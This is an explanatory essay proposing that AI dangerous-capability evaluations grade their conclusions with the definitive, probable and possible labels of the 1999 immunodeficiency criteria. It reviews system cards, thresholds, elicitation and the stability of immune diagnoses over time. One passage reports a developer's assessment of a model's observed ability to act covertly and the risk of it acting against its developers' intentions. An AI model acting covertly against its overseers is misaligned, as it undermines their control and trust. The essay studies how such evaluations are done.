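# Definitive, Probable, Possible: Grading the Conclusions of Dangerous-Capability Evaluations by Their Chance of Later Confirmation

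## Why would a test of dangerous AI abilities borrow labels from a medical guideline?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish their conclusions, often in phrases such as "the model does not cross the threshold" or "we cannot rule out" the ability in question. They rarely estimate how likely a conclusion is to survive better testing. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of a threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but said it held this judgment "with some uncertainty", which could mean a one-in-fifty chance of being wrong or a one-in-three chance.

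Medicine has a precedent for attaching probabilities to labels. In *Diagnostic Criteria for Immunodeficiencies*, Conley, Notarangelo and Etzioni (1999) sorted diagnoses of certain immune disorders into definitive, probable and possible. They assumed that a patient with a definitive diagnosis had a better than 98% chance of having the same diagnosis twenty years later, and that a patient with a probable diagnosis had a better than 85% chance. They gave no figure for a possible diagnosis.

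The guideline covers primary immunodeficiencies, which are immune system disorders present from birth and usually genetic. Doctors now often call them inborn errors of immunity. *Primary immunodeficiency* (2018), by McCusker, Upton and Warrington, explains that many of them leave patients unusually prone to infection. By 1999 geneticists had traced many of these disorders to particular genes, but some still had no useful laboratory test. Conley and colleagues, who wrote for a pan-American and a European society of immunologists, wanted physicians in different places to use the same definitions when they enrolled patients in research studies. Their labels therefore had to cover both patients diagnosed by a gene test and patients diagnosed from symptoms and blood results.

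An AI evaluation team is in a comparable position. It has to reach a conclusion before a release date, using tests it knows are imperfect, and someone with more time or better methods may later find that the conclusion was wrong. Neither the immunologists nor the evaluators drew this comparison, and nobody is known to have applied the three labels to AI, so a scheme that does so is a new proposal and may not work. One reason for doubt is that a model's abilities depend partly on the software and tools people put around it, whereas an inherited mutation stays with the patient for twenty years.

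### How an evaluation team reaches its conclusion

AI companies do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in outsiders for some of the rest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped build the virology tests, and METR, an independent evaluator, examined how far the model could speed up AI research. Governments also run testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, counts these institutes among the bodies that regularly publish results.

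The simplest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test that includes images, while human experts averaged 0.221. In red teaming, people try to get dangerous help from the model and judge the help they get. Anthropic asked specialists to rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert), and the biologists' median rating was 2. An uplift study compares people given the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search, often in a randomised trial.

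The model beat the experts' average on the virology questions by a wide margin, yet no red-teaming expert has so far rated any of Anthropic's models at the level of a world-leading specialist. Somebody has to weigh these results against each other. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) called such assessments ultimately "a function of vibes", but granted that the decisions are good most of the time.

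The team compares its evidence with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. For models that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic screens conversations in real time, controls who gets exemptions from the screening, pays outsiders who find ways around it, and protects the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

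Neither definition contains a test score. Mowshowitz agreed that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but still asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to answer that question before they run a test, by naming the scores that would be strong evidence that a capability is present (a rule-in result) or absent (a rule-out result). In their invented example, a team registers beforehand that scoring below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. Any higher score would be only slight evidence for that ability, and so could not rule it in, because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

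Even a low score means little unless the testers got the model to do its best. The word for that effort is elicitation, and it includes better prompts, tools, extra computing time and further training. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate its effect with made-up figures for a single model:

| Testing conditions | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1–52.5% |
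| Additional scaffolding (software that organises the model's work) | 52.6% | 47.9–57.3% |
| Additional scaffolding, larger resource limit, best of five attempts | 63.7% | 58.9–68.5% |

The model is the same in every row. Suppose a team applied a 60% rule-out line to these scores, a combination of two separate examples that McCaslin and colleagues do not make themselves. Under standard conditions, the team would report strong evidence that the ability is absent, but with the fullest elicitation it could not. The confidence interval around the standard score would not have revealed this, since its upper end is eleven points below the score in the last row. Such an interval reflects random variation between repeated runs. It does not include the chance that the testers missed a better method, which often decides whether a negative conclusion lasts.

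A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can fail a test by declining to answer, so Anthropic generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the safeguards for its red teaming. It suspected that this version's scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's, and acknowledged that the mismatch modestly reduced its confidence in the assessment. Those weaknesses were part of the case for concluding that the model fell short of CB-2, so the mismatch may have made that case look stronger than it was.

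Developers publish all this in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which accompanies a new model and gives its evaluation results and conclusions. The card for Mythos 5.1 has about 210 pages. About sixteen cover the chemical and biological tests, and much of the rest covers cybersecurity, the model's behaviour and its general abilities. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. Its *Risk Report* (2026) grades several claims in words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". McCaslin and colleagues complain that many system cards give too little information about how the developer ran the tests and how the results led to the conclusion. Their 28-item checklist includes the conditions that would falsify a conclusion, but not the probability that the conclusion is right.

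### Calibration and the reference standard

A stated probability is useful only if it bears some relation to what happens, and calibration is how closely the two agree. Suppose an evaluation team publishes twenty conclusions and gives each an 85% chance of holding up. The team was well calibrated if seventeen (85%) later prove right, and overconfident if only twelve (60%) do. A single conclusion can't show whether the team is well calibrated, since a conclusion with an 85% chance of being right will still be wrong about one time in seven.

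Good calibration is not enough on its own. Suppose that seventeen of twenty models lack some dangerous ability and three have it. A team that reports "85% likely to lack it" for every model is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the three. This is a reason to use several labels instead of the same estimate for every model. The labels have to separate conclusions that nearly always last from those that fail more often, and the conclusions under each label have to last at the rate given for that label.

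Counting how many conclusions proved right also requires a reference standard, meaning later or better evidence against which to judge the earlier conclusion. In immunology, the clearest example is a gene test. Suppose a physician sees a boy with repeated infections and almost no B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. The likely diagnosis is X-linked agammaglobulinemia, an inherited disease caused by mutations in the BTK gene. If a laboratory later finds a BTK mutation, that confirms the diagnosis. If it finds that a different gene is responsible, the physician has to change the diagnosis, which is called a reclassification. The term also covers later changes to the category of a gene variant or an AI model.

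In *Clinical characteristics and genetic profiles of 174 patients with X-linked agammaglobulinemia*, clinicians in Shanghai applied the 1999 criteria to patients seen between 2000 and 2015. A definitive diagnosis required a male patient with less than 2% B cells and at least one further finding, such as a BTK mutation or the absence of the protein the gene normally produces.

Conley and colleagues considered mutation detection the most reliable way to make a diagnosis, but some people carry harmless variants in the same genes, so the criteria also require a clinical or laboratory finding characteristic of the disorder. A reference standard can be imperfect, as long as it is more reliable than the evidence it checks. AI evaluation has no settled equivalent of the gene test, and without one nobody can check whether an 85% chance of later confirmation was accurate.

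The check also needs a follow-up period, the time after which someone compares the conclusion with the reference standard. In the 1999 criteria it is twenty years. That would be far too long for AI. Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and released the model's successor in November.

### Capability, confidence and risk

Evaluation reports often merge three separate matters: how capable a model is, how sure the team is of that, and how much harm could follow. In an AI version of the scheme, the labels definitive, probable and possible would describe only how sure the team is of a conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. A "possible" finding that the model has a dangerous ability would be weakly supported, but it might still be more urgent than a reassuring "definitive" finding that the model lacks the ability.

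The difference between capability and risk is clearest when a company sells one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The model's capabilities are the same in both products, but the potential for harm differs because it also depends on who can use the model and which safeguards apply.

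Confidence is harder to see because developers tend to fold it into their statements about capability and risk. When Anthropic assessed another model, Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, it reasoned that the model's observed ability to act covertly did not reduce Anthropic's confidence in the assessment, and that the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions was therefore very low. This reasoning combined capability, confidence and risk within two sentences. By September Anthropic had raised its estimate of the same kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Someone who saw only the two grades would naturally assume that the newer model was more dangerous, but Anthropic explained that the change reflected its increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents.

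Safeguards also don't show how sure a team is. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds it hard to say with full confidence that the model has them. It concluded that the model does not reach CB-2, but still placed wider restrictions on biology than it had for weaker models. Both precautions may be sensible, but an outsider could infer little from them about the strength of the evidence.

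A dispute from November 2026 shows what a separate grade for confidence would add. Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated research partly by whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. METR's factor and Anthropic's doubling may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, the best estimate is just below two and much of the range is above it, so "not crossed" could be the most reasonable conclusion and still deserve no label stronger than "possible".

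## What do definitive, probable and possible mean in the 1999 immunodeficiency criteria?

By the late 1990s, immunologists had learned from gene discoveries that mutations in the same gene could cause severe or mild illness, and that patients with identical symptoms and blood results did not always have mutations in the same gene. Conley and colleagues therefore re-examined the diagnostic criteria for each disorder. They intended the criteria mainly for enrolling patients in research, but thought they might also help physicians diagnose individual patients.

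Each label applies to a named disorder. A definitive diagnosis usually requires the disorder's characteristic findings and a documented fault in the responsible gene, its mRNA (the copy of the gene that a cell uses to make a protein) or the protein. A patient with a probable diagnosis has all the characteristic clinical and laboratory findings but no documented fault. A patient with a possible diagnosis has only some of the findings.

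### The numbers are assumptions

Conley and colleagues presented the 98% and 85% figures as assumptions and reported no data behind them. For some disorders, nobody could have had such data. Geneticists traced X-linked agammaglobulinemia (XLA) to the BTK gene only in 1993, so in 1999 no patient's diagnosis based on that gene was more than about six years old.

*Mutations in Btk in Patients with Presumed X-Linked Agammaglobulinemia*, published in 1998, covered 101 families in which physicians had diagnosed XLA. The researchers found BTK mutations in 38 of the 40 families with several affected members and in 56 of the 61 with an isolated case, or 93% overall. Most other laboratories had found mutations in 80–90% of males with a presumed diagnosis. These percentages are close to the 85% for a probable diagnosis and may have influenced it, though Conley and colleagues did not mention a connection.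 However, the mutation percentages measure how often a gene test agreed with physicians at one point in time, in one disorder, while the 85% covers twenty years and every disorder with a probable tier.

Both figures are lower limits. *Possible primary immunodeficiency presenting with gastrointestinal symptoms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) mistakenly gave the chance for a probable diagnosis as 85–97%, although the 1999 criteria set no upper limit. Physicians choose the label from the evidence, but the range suggests that they first estimate the chance and then look up the label. Even if a patient had a 99% chance of keeping a probable diagnosis, it would stay probable until someone documented the fault.

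Lower limits are also easier to satisfy than point estimates. If 99% of probable diagnoses lasted twenty years, the claim of "greater than 85%" would be true, but a team that had put the chance at 85% each time would have been badly underconfident. Follow-up can therefore show that the 1999 figures were too high, but not that they were too low. It can't show either for possible diagnoses, which have no figure.

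The prediction is about whether the diagnosis will stay the same, which isn't quite whether it was right. A mistaken diagnosis will last if no physician revisits it, and a correct one may change because the patient's condition changes. For example, some people with IgA deficiency (a lack of one class of antibody) develop a broader antibody disorder over time, according to ESID's *Diagnostic criteria for PID*, the online version of the European Society for Immunodeficiencies' lists, which includes later additions. Anyone counting reclassifications would have to decide whether to count such a patient's original diagnosis as an error.

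### How evidence earns a label

For most disorders, the first requirement is an inclusion criterion, the clinical or laboratory finding that is most consistently abnormal. In XLA it is a B cell count below 2%. In chronic granulomatous disease, in which white blood cells called neutrophils fail to kill certain microbes, it is a chemical reaction in those cells at less than 5% of normal strength. Conley and colleagues made an exception for testing before or soon after birth, when finding a family's known mutation in the fetus or newborn can be enough for a definitive diagnosis.

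A genetic fault and the right finding do not always make a diagnosis definitive. Many patients with DiGeorge syndrome lack a piece of chromosome 22. ESID classes the diagnosis as probable if a child has this deletion and a moderately low count of T cells (another type of white blood cell). The diagnosis can be definitive without the deletion if the child has a much lower T cell count, a particular kind of heart defect and a long-lasting shortage of calcium in the blood.

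Missing mRNA or protein can make a diagnosis definitive, as a mutation can, but only for some disorders. Conley and colleagues warned that cells may make certain proteins briefly or in tiny amounts, and that some useful tests did not yet exist. Failure to detect a protein is strong evidence only if the test would have detected it had it been there. The list for X-linked hyper IgM syndrome seems to reflect this caution. Patients with that disorder have mutations in the gene for CD40 ligand, a protein on the surface of activated T cells. Failure to detect CD40 ligand counts only towards a probable diagnosis, whereas a missing BTK protein can make a diagnosis of XLA definitive.

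For some disorders, the criteria for "probable" are also looser than the general definition suggests. A probable diagnosis of XLA requires all four items on a list. For ataxia telangiectasia, a disorder of movement and immunity, three of four are enough in a patient with worsening coordination, and for Wiskott–Aldrich syndrome, one of five is enough in a boy with few and unusually small platelets. All three diagnoses carry the same assumed chance of more than 85%. ESID gives no criteria for a possible diagnosis of chronic granulomatous disease, severe combined immunodeficiency or IgA deficiency.

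"No documented fault" can describe a patient who has never had a gene test or one whose test found nothing, and these two patients have very different chances of having a mutation. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 patients with the full picture of XLA have a BTK mutation, roughly in line with *Inborn errors of human B cell development, differentiation, and function*, which attributes about 85% of agammaglobulinemia to BTK. Suppose also that the gene test detects 90% of those mutations, a figure invented for this example. The test finds 765 mutations and leaves 235 patients with a negative result, of whom 85 have a mutation. A negative result therefore lowers a patient's chance of having a mutation from 85% to about 36%.

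Conley and colleagues partly dealt with this by providing separate "phenotypic criteria" for patients with all the typical findings but no mutation and a normal protein. But a patient with a negative gene test and no protein test could still receive the probable label. The calculation above is an illustration, not part of the criteria, but it suggests that a label should depend on the tests run as well as the faults found.

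### When relatives count as evidence

Family history can stand in for a gene test in several X-linked disorders. A boy gets his only X chromosome from his mother, so a fault on it may also affect the relatives named in the lists: maternal uncles (her brothers), cousins (her sisters' sons) and nephews (his sisters' sons). If the same unusual disease appears in males who are related through healthy women, an X-linked fault is by far the most likely explanation. The lists leave out brothers. Conley and colleagues gave no reason, but it is probably because brothers share both parents and so could instead have a recessive disease, in which a child inherits a faulty copy of a gene from each parent.

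Having affected relatives strengthens a diagnosis only if the patient's own findings are distinctive. Under the ESID criteria for X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, which leaves infants with almost no T cells, a boy has a definitive diagnosis if he has affected maternal uncles and the characteristic pattern of three types of white blood cell. If his only known abnormality is a high proportion of B cells, the diagnosis is only possible, even with the same family history.

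For the same reason, an affected sibling can't make an atypical case definitive. A boy might have slightly odd blood results and a brother with typical XLA. The brother's illness makes the diagnosis more plausible, but if their mother carries the mutation, each of her sons has an even chance of not inheriting it, and the odd results may have another cause. Conley and colleagues therefore required that a mutation be found before such a case could be called definitive.

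A lack of affected relatives is weak evidence against a diagnosis. About half of patients with a mutation-confirmed X-linked immunodeficiency have no family history of it, because theirs is the first case caused by a new mutation. A rare recessive disorder is more likely when the parents are related, but having unrelated parents is also weak evidence against one, since many patients inherit two different mutations in the same gene.

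### A disorder with a known gene

XLA is the scheme at its tidiest. The published list, *X-Linked Agammaglobulinemia*, applies only to males with less than 2% B cells. (Laboratories count B cells by a surface marker, CD19, and the normal range is about 4–18%.) Each label then needs further evidence:

| Label | Further evidence |
|---|---|
| Definitive | At least one of: a BTK mutation; no BTK mRNA in neutrophils or monocytes; BTK protein missing from platelets or monocytes; a B cell count below 2% in an uncle, cousin or nephew related through the female line |
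| Probable | All of: recurrent bacterial infections from the first five years of life; low IgG, IgM and IgA for the patient's age; absent isohemagglutinins or a poor response to vaccines; exclusion of other causes of low antibodies |
| Possible | Exclusion of other causes of low antibodies, and at least one of: recurrent bacterial infections from the first five years; low IgG, IgM and IgA; absent isohemagglutinins |

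IgG, IgM and IgA are the main classes of antibody. "Low" means more than two standard deviations below the average for the patient's age. Isohemagglutinins are antibodies that people normally make against blood groups other than their own.

A patient's diagnosis can move from possible to definitive as the evidence improves, even though his disease stays the same. For example, a three-year-old with repeated pneumonia and 0.5% B cells has possible XLA once his physician has excluded other causes. The diagnosis becomes probable if tests then show that all three antibody classes are low and that he responds poorly to vaccines. Finding a BTK mutation makes it definitive.

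A patient can meet the definitive criteria without first meeting the probable ones. *Delayed diagnosis of X-linked agammaglobulinaemia in a boy with recurrent meningitis* describes a boy whose IgG was nearly normal and whose IgA was normal during his first bout of bacterial meningitis. His physicians did not recognise XLA until a second bout at the age of eight. His first antibody results did not meet the probable criteria, which require all three antibody classes to be low, but a low B cell count and a BTK mutation would have made the diagnosis definitive straight away. The same report cites a survey of 73 Italian patients, three of whom had substantial IgG at diagnosis. Most of the atypical patients still had less than 1% B cells, which supports using B cells rather than antibodies as the inclusion criterion.

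A definitive diagnosis does not require the patient to be ill. *A minimally hypomorphic mutation in Btk resulting in reduced B cell numbers* (2008) describes a healthy 58-year-old man, found during family studies, who had a BTK mutation and 0.85% B cells. His antibodies were borderline low, but he had normal levels of protection against tetanus and several strains of pneumococcus. Under the 1999 criteria, he has definitive XLA. The label reflects the strength of the evidence that he has the disorder, so a physician can't use it to tell how sick he is or will become.

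### A disorder without one

Common variable immunodeficiency (CVID) has no definitive tier. The published list, *Common Variable Immunodeficiency (CVI)*, contains only probable and possible diagnoses, as do ESID's version and the reprint by Ameratunga, Brewerton and colleagues (2014) in *Comparison of Diagnostic Criteria for Common Variable Immunodeficiency Disorder*. The highest label a patient with CVID can receive is therefore "probable", which has an assumed chance of more than 85%.

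People with common variable immunodeficiency (CVID) make too little antibody. Probable and possible CVID both require that the disorder began after the age of two, that the patient lacks isohemagglutinins or responds poorly to vaccines, and that the physician has excluded defined causes of low antibodies. A possible diagnosis requires a low level of one antibody class (IgG, IgA or IgM), and a probable diagnosis requires low levels of two. The criteria were meant to standardise enrolment, but published copies differ on which two classes count. One version accepts any two, while ESID's version and the reprint by Ameratunga and colleagues require one of them to be IgG. A patient with low IgM and IgA but normal IgG would have probable CVID under the first wording and only possible CVID under the second.

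The unknown cause of most cases can't fully explain why CVID has no definitive tier, because ESID allows a definitive diagnosis of IgA deficiency without any gene test. That diagnosis is little more than a name for a very low IgA level in someone whose other antibodies are normal. In *New diagnostic criteria for common variable immune deficiency (CVID)*, Ameratunga, Woon and colleagues (2013) described CVID as probably a mixture of different disorders and as a diagnosis of exclusion. A physician diagnoses CVID by ruling out everything else, and may have missed another explanation.

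*Novel BTK Mutation in Patient with Late Diagnosis of X-Linked Agammaglobulinemia* describes one such miss. Physicians had diagnosed a man with CVID based on his history and lack of antibodies. A later work-up, prompted by a skin lymphoma, found no B cells and a BTK mutation. His nephews also had XLA. If their B cell counts were also below 2%, the 1999 criteria would have made his diagnosis of XLA definitive without a gene test. Physicians have to exclude XLA before diagnosing CVID, so the mistake came from an incomplete search for other causes rather than a flaw in the rule.

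New genetic evidence therefore affects the two disorders in opposite ways. A BTK mutation can turn probable XLA into definitive XLA, whereas a CVID patient found to have a single-gene cause no longer has CVID by definition. *Common Variable Immunodeficiency Disorders as a Model for Assessing COVID-19 Vaccine Responses* reports such a cause in about 25% of patients in populations where marriage between relatives is uncommon. If that share applied to patients with probable CVID, and all of them eventually had full genetic testing, fewer than 85% would keep the diagnosis. An AI capability would be in a similar position to CVID if nobody could name a test that would confirm it, and following the 1999 example would mean having no definitive label for it.

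About 2.5% of the general population also falls below the CVID criteria's threshold for low IgG, and a patient can meet the criteria without symptoms. Ameratunga and colleagues pointed out that the criteria don't specify which vaccines to use, although poor responses to the diphtheria vaccine are common even in healthy people, and up to 18% of patients with CVID respond adequately to one of the pneumococcal vaccines. Two careful physicians could therefore follow the criteria and label the same person differently because they chose different vaccines. A benchmark score has the same weakness if the rule that uses it doesn't specify the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

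### What the scheme leaves out

All three labels grade only the conclusion that a patient has a disorder. Some of the lists also include criteria for excluding one. For example, ESID lists normal adhesion as a reason to reject a diagnosis of leukocyte adhesion deficiency, in which white blood cells can't stick to blood vessel walls and so have trouble reaching an infection. But neither ESID nor Conley and colleagues attached a probability to such a rejection, or sorted rejections into firmer and weaker ones.

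A patient who qualifies for no label may still have the disease. Conley and colleagues acknowledged that some patients with a mutation in the relevant gene would not meet the criteria for a probable or even a possible diagnosis. In XLA, for example, a man with a proven BTK mutation and 3% B cells gets no label because he is above the 2% limit. Some BTK mutations only weaken the protein, and *Research-based flow cytometry assays for pathogenic assessment in the human B-cell biology* cites patients with BTK variants who had normal IgG, who lacked only IgM, or whose disease went unrecognised until adulthood. Conley and colleagues added a short description of the range of disease to each list to make up for the strict criteria, but a patient who matches only the description still gets no label.

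This trade-off was reasonable for research enrolment, because a study of XLA loses little by excluding a few unusual patients and gains a group that other researchers can reproduce. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model has more to lose from a missed case, and usually wants to know whether it can rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic made such a negative judgment when it found that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, and the 1999 criteria have no rule for grading it.

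## Did immunodeficiency diagnoses stand as the criteria assumed?

The first patients labeled under the 1999 criteria reached the twenty-year mark in 2019. No published study appears to have gone back to such patients and counted, for each label, how many still had the same diagnosis, so the 98% and 85% figures remain untested.

Researchers have had the material for such a count. *Lessons Learned From the Clinical Presentation of Common Variable Immunodeficiency Disorders*, a systematic review, includes 27 studies that used the 1999 criteria, and ESID lists a registry report on 30,628 patients from 1994 to 2024. One obstacle is that researchers usually assemble a group of patients to describe a disease, so they leave out anyone who turned out not to have it. A hospital in Milan has followed patients with CVID since 1984, but *Long-term follow-up in common variable immunodeficiency* covers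 only those whose diagnosis also held up under later criteria, so it cannot show how many diagnoses failed.

Some papers mention the patients they left out. *The Allergic Phenotype of Children and Adolescents with Selective IgA Deficiency* describes 67 children, after excluding two whose IgA had become normal and one who had developed what looked like CVID. Counting those three, about 4% of 70 diagnoses had changed, and the median follow-up was only three years. ESID's lists allow a definitive diagnosis of IgA deficiency, and fewer than 2% of definitive diagnoses should change in twenty years. Three cases are very few, and some of these children may not have met the definitive criteria, but this is the closest to direct evidence against the 98% figure.

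### What happened to patients over time

The longest follow-up of a weakly defined diagnosis comes from three Italian hospitals. In *The Evolutionary Scenario of Pediatric Unclassified Primary Antibody Deficiency to Adulthood*, Sgrulletti, Costagliola and colleagues (2023) followed 23 children for a mean of 14 years (range 3 to 32). All had been diagnosed with unclassified primary antibody deficiency between the ages of one and three. ESID's later definitions use this residual category for patients who have low antibodies or respond poorly to vaccines and who usually also have infections or autoimmune problems. The 1999 label "possible" differs because it always applies to a named disorder, as in "possible CVID".

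| Diagnosis | At age four | At last follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified antibody deficiency | 10 | 7 |
| Transient low antibodies | 8 | 10 |
| IgA deficiency | 3 | 2 |
| CVID | 2 | 3 |
| Isolated IgM deficiency | 0 | 1 |

Only seven of the 23 children (30%) kept the original diagnosis, and three of those were siblings with variants in the same gene, so they are hardly independent cases. Six moved to a different antibody disorder. The other ten recovered, two of them only at 16 and 17. A study that followed the children only to age four would have counted those two as having a lasting disease.

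Nineteen of these children were tested at the start for their response to pneumococcal vaccine. All seven who responded poorly went on to have a lasting deficiency, while eight of the twelve who responded normally recovered. A physician who knew this pattern could have given the two groups quite different chances of a lasting disorder, even though both had the same diagnosis. However, Sgrulletti and colleagues found the pattern by looking back at the same children, so it would need to hold in a new group before anyone relied on it.

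Other young children with low antibodies have recovered at similar rates. *Symptomatic hypogammaglobulinemia in infancy and childhood* reports that more than half of 32 patients had normal antibody levels after a mean of about three years, and cites another group in which 70% had recovered after ten years.

Diagnoses in adults seem to last better. *Unexpectedly High Prevalence of Common Variable Immunodeficiency in Finland* (Selenius, Martelius and colleagues, 2017) reassessed patients diagnosed with CVID between 1960 and 2015. The researchers set aside nine of 141 because a lymphoma or another blood disease probably explained their low antibodies. They classed 106 of the remaining 132 as probable and 26 as possible, using a slightly modified version of the 1999 criteria. So 94% of the 141 kept the diagnosis, which would be consistent with the 85% assumption. But the researchers assigned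 these labels during the reassessment, so nobody has yet followed the patients to see whether the labels hold. They also excluded patients with doubtful diagnoses who refused to be retested, and some of those diagnoses would presumably have failed.

The largest count comes from ESID's registry, which introduced new definitions in 2014 and checked existing entries against them. *The European Society for Immunodeficiencies (ESID) registry working definitions* (de Vries, 2019) reports that this check moved 176 of 1,704 patients with CVID to 22 other immunodeficiencies. About 90% of patients kept the diagnosis, including 92% of adults but only 73% of children. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 85%, because twenty years had not passed for all the patients and they had entered the registry without standard definitions. De Vries attributed the changes partly to progress in genetics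 and partly to that lack of standards.

### What gene sequencing changed

Sequencing is a harder test of a diagnosis than the passage of time, because it can reveal the cause of a disease that physicians named from symptoms and blood results. Stray-Pedersen, Sorte and Samarakoon (2017), in *Primary immunodeficiency diseases*, sequenced the protein-coding DNA of patients from 278 families in 22 countries. They found a likely genetic cause in 110 families. The result changed the earlier diagnosis in 60 of these (55%) and the patient's care in 26.

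Arts, Simons and colleagues (2019), in *Exome sequencing in routine diagnostics*, later cited this as evidence that physicians had misdiagnosed 55% of 110 cases. "Misdiagnosed" is too strong, because a quarter of the genetic findings were in genes that researchers had linked to disease only in the previous five years, so those patients' correct diagnoses had not existed for long. The 110 families were also unusual, since none of the 278 had a genetic diagnosis when they enrolled, despite conventional testing. The study therefore left out patients whose disease was easy to confirm. For the same reason, the 55% figure provides almost no evidence about definitive diagnoses, most of which rest on a documented genetic fault.

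Two of the cases are relevant to the rules for assigning a label. One patient had a BTK variant that an earlier standard gene test had missed, which supports treating a negative test as weaker evidence than a positive one. In another family, physicians suspected that two relatives had the same disease, but sequencing found faults in two different genes. Neither gene is on the X chromosome, so under the 1999 lists, one relative's illness would not have counted as proof of the other's diagnosis.

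In 12 of the 110 families, the patient probably had two genetic diseases. If a physician had correctly diagnosed only one, it isn't clear whether the patient would still have "the same diagnosis" after the second was found.

The genetic evidence was itself unsettled. Of the 148 variants that Stray-Pedersen and colleagues thought might cause or contribute to disease, about a third were "variants of uncertain significance", meaning geneticists could not yet tell whether they were harmful. In *Genetics in a Danish Common Variable Immunodeficiency Cohort*, Drabe, Laustsen and colleagues (2025) re-examined 54 such variants after a median of 3.9 years, using newer guidelines and published findings. Seventeen (31%) had changed category. By the counts in their results, six had moved up to "likely pathogenic", and the other eleven had been reclassified as benign or likely benign or had dropped out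 of consideration.

These were changes in the evidence about a variant, and a patient could have CVID both before and after one. The study also included three patients with a definite molecular diagnosis, all of whom kept it. This fits the 1999 assumption that a diagnosis with a proven mutation is very stable, but the support is weak, because all three would keep their diagnosis one time in eight even if half of all such diagnoses failed.

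### Diagnoses that last because nobody checks them

*Does CVID exist in children?* (Gkantaras and Seidel, 2026) analysed 7,525 patients listed in ESID's registry as having CVID. Of these, 646 had a known single-gene defect. The registry keeps the physician's diagnosis after a genetic result unless the physician changes it, so these patients still had CVID on file. Since CVID is a diagnosis of exclusion, many of the 646 would arguably no longer qualify under the 1999 criteria.

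Only 2,145 of the 7,525 patients had a recorded gene test. This allows a rough calculation, which Gkantaras and Seidel did not make, of how many would keep the diagnosis if a single-gene defect ended it:

| Assumption | Share keeping the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No untested patient has a single-gene defect | 91% |
| Untested patients have such defects as often as tested ones | 70% |

The true share is probably between the two. Physicians were more likely to test patients whose first symptoms included autoimmunity or similar problems, and single-gene defects were more common in those patients. The 85% for a probable diagnosis lies inside this range, so the registry can't show whether it was too high. The registry also stops counting patients as having CVID once their physicians change the diagnosis, and including them would lower both figures.

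The lower figure in the table depends heavily on which genetic findings count as a cause. TNFRSF13B, which carries the instructions for a protein called TACI, was the most commonly affected gene, with defects in 239 of the 646 patients. Ameratunga and colleagues noted that healthy people can also have TACI mutations, though less often, and their own criteria treat such a mutation as evidence for CVID. If patients with a TNFRSF13B defect kept their CVID diagnosis, the figure would rise from 70% to 81%.

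The patient's age matters too. Among living patients with a recorded gene test, 58% of children had a single-gene defect, compared with 27% of adults. Gkantaras and Seidel concluded that CVID in a child is best treated as a provisional diagnosis. The 1999 criteria assumed that a three-year-old and a fifty-year-old with the same findings had the same chance of keeping the diagnosis.

### How the categories moved

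*Relevance of laboratory testing for the diagnosis of primary immunodeficiencies* (Abraham, 2011) reported more than 200 primary immunodeficiencies and at least 170 associated genetic defects. Ten years later the number of well-defined single-gene disorders had passed 400, according to *Clinical Utility of Whole Exome Sequencing and Targeted Panels*. Many of these discoveries split an older disease category, because some of its patients turned out to have a newly defined one.

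*Inborn Errors of Immunity on the Island of Ireland* reports on a patient whose diagnosis changed from CVID to activated PI3K-delta syndrome after researchers had described that syndrome and a gene test had become available. Another patient waited 33 years for a diagnosis because nobody had described the disease until the patient was in their thirties. More careful physicians could not have reached either diagnosis much earlier.

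The definition of CVID also changed for reasons unrelated to particular genes. Suppose a healthy woman of thirty has an IgG level of 6 grams per litre, low IgM, normal IgA and a poor response to vaccines, and her physician has excluded other causes. She has probable CVID under the 1999 criteria. The criteria that Ameratunga and colleagues proposed in 2013 require an IgG level below 5, so they would instead classify her as having "hypogammaglobulinemia of uncertain significance". ESID's 2014 definition requires low IgA as well as low IgG, and either symptoms or an affected relative, so she does not meet that definition either.

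Selenius and colleagues applied three sets of criteria to 132 Finnish patients. The 1999 criteria gave 106 probable and 26 possible diagnoses, and the 2013 criteria gave 109 and 23. These totals are close, but they don't show how many patients switched labels. The 2015 International Consensus Document recognises only definite CVID, and 63 patients met its criteria. Another 50 would have met them if their old records had included a vaccine test. A patient could therefore move from "probable", the highest 1999 label for CVID, to "definite" without any new evidence.

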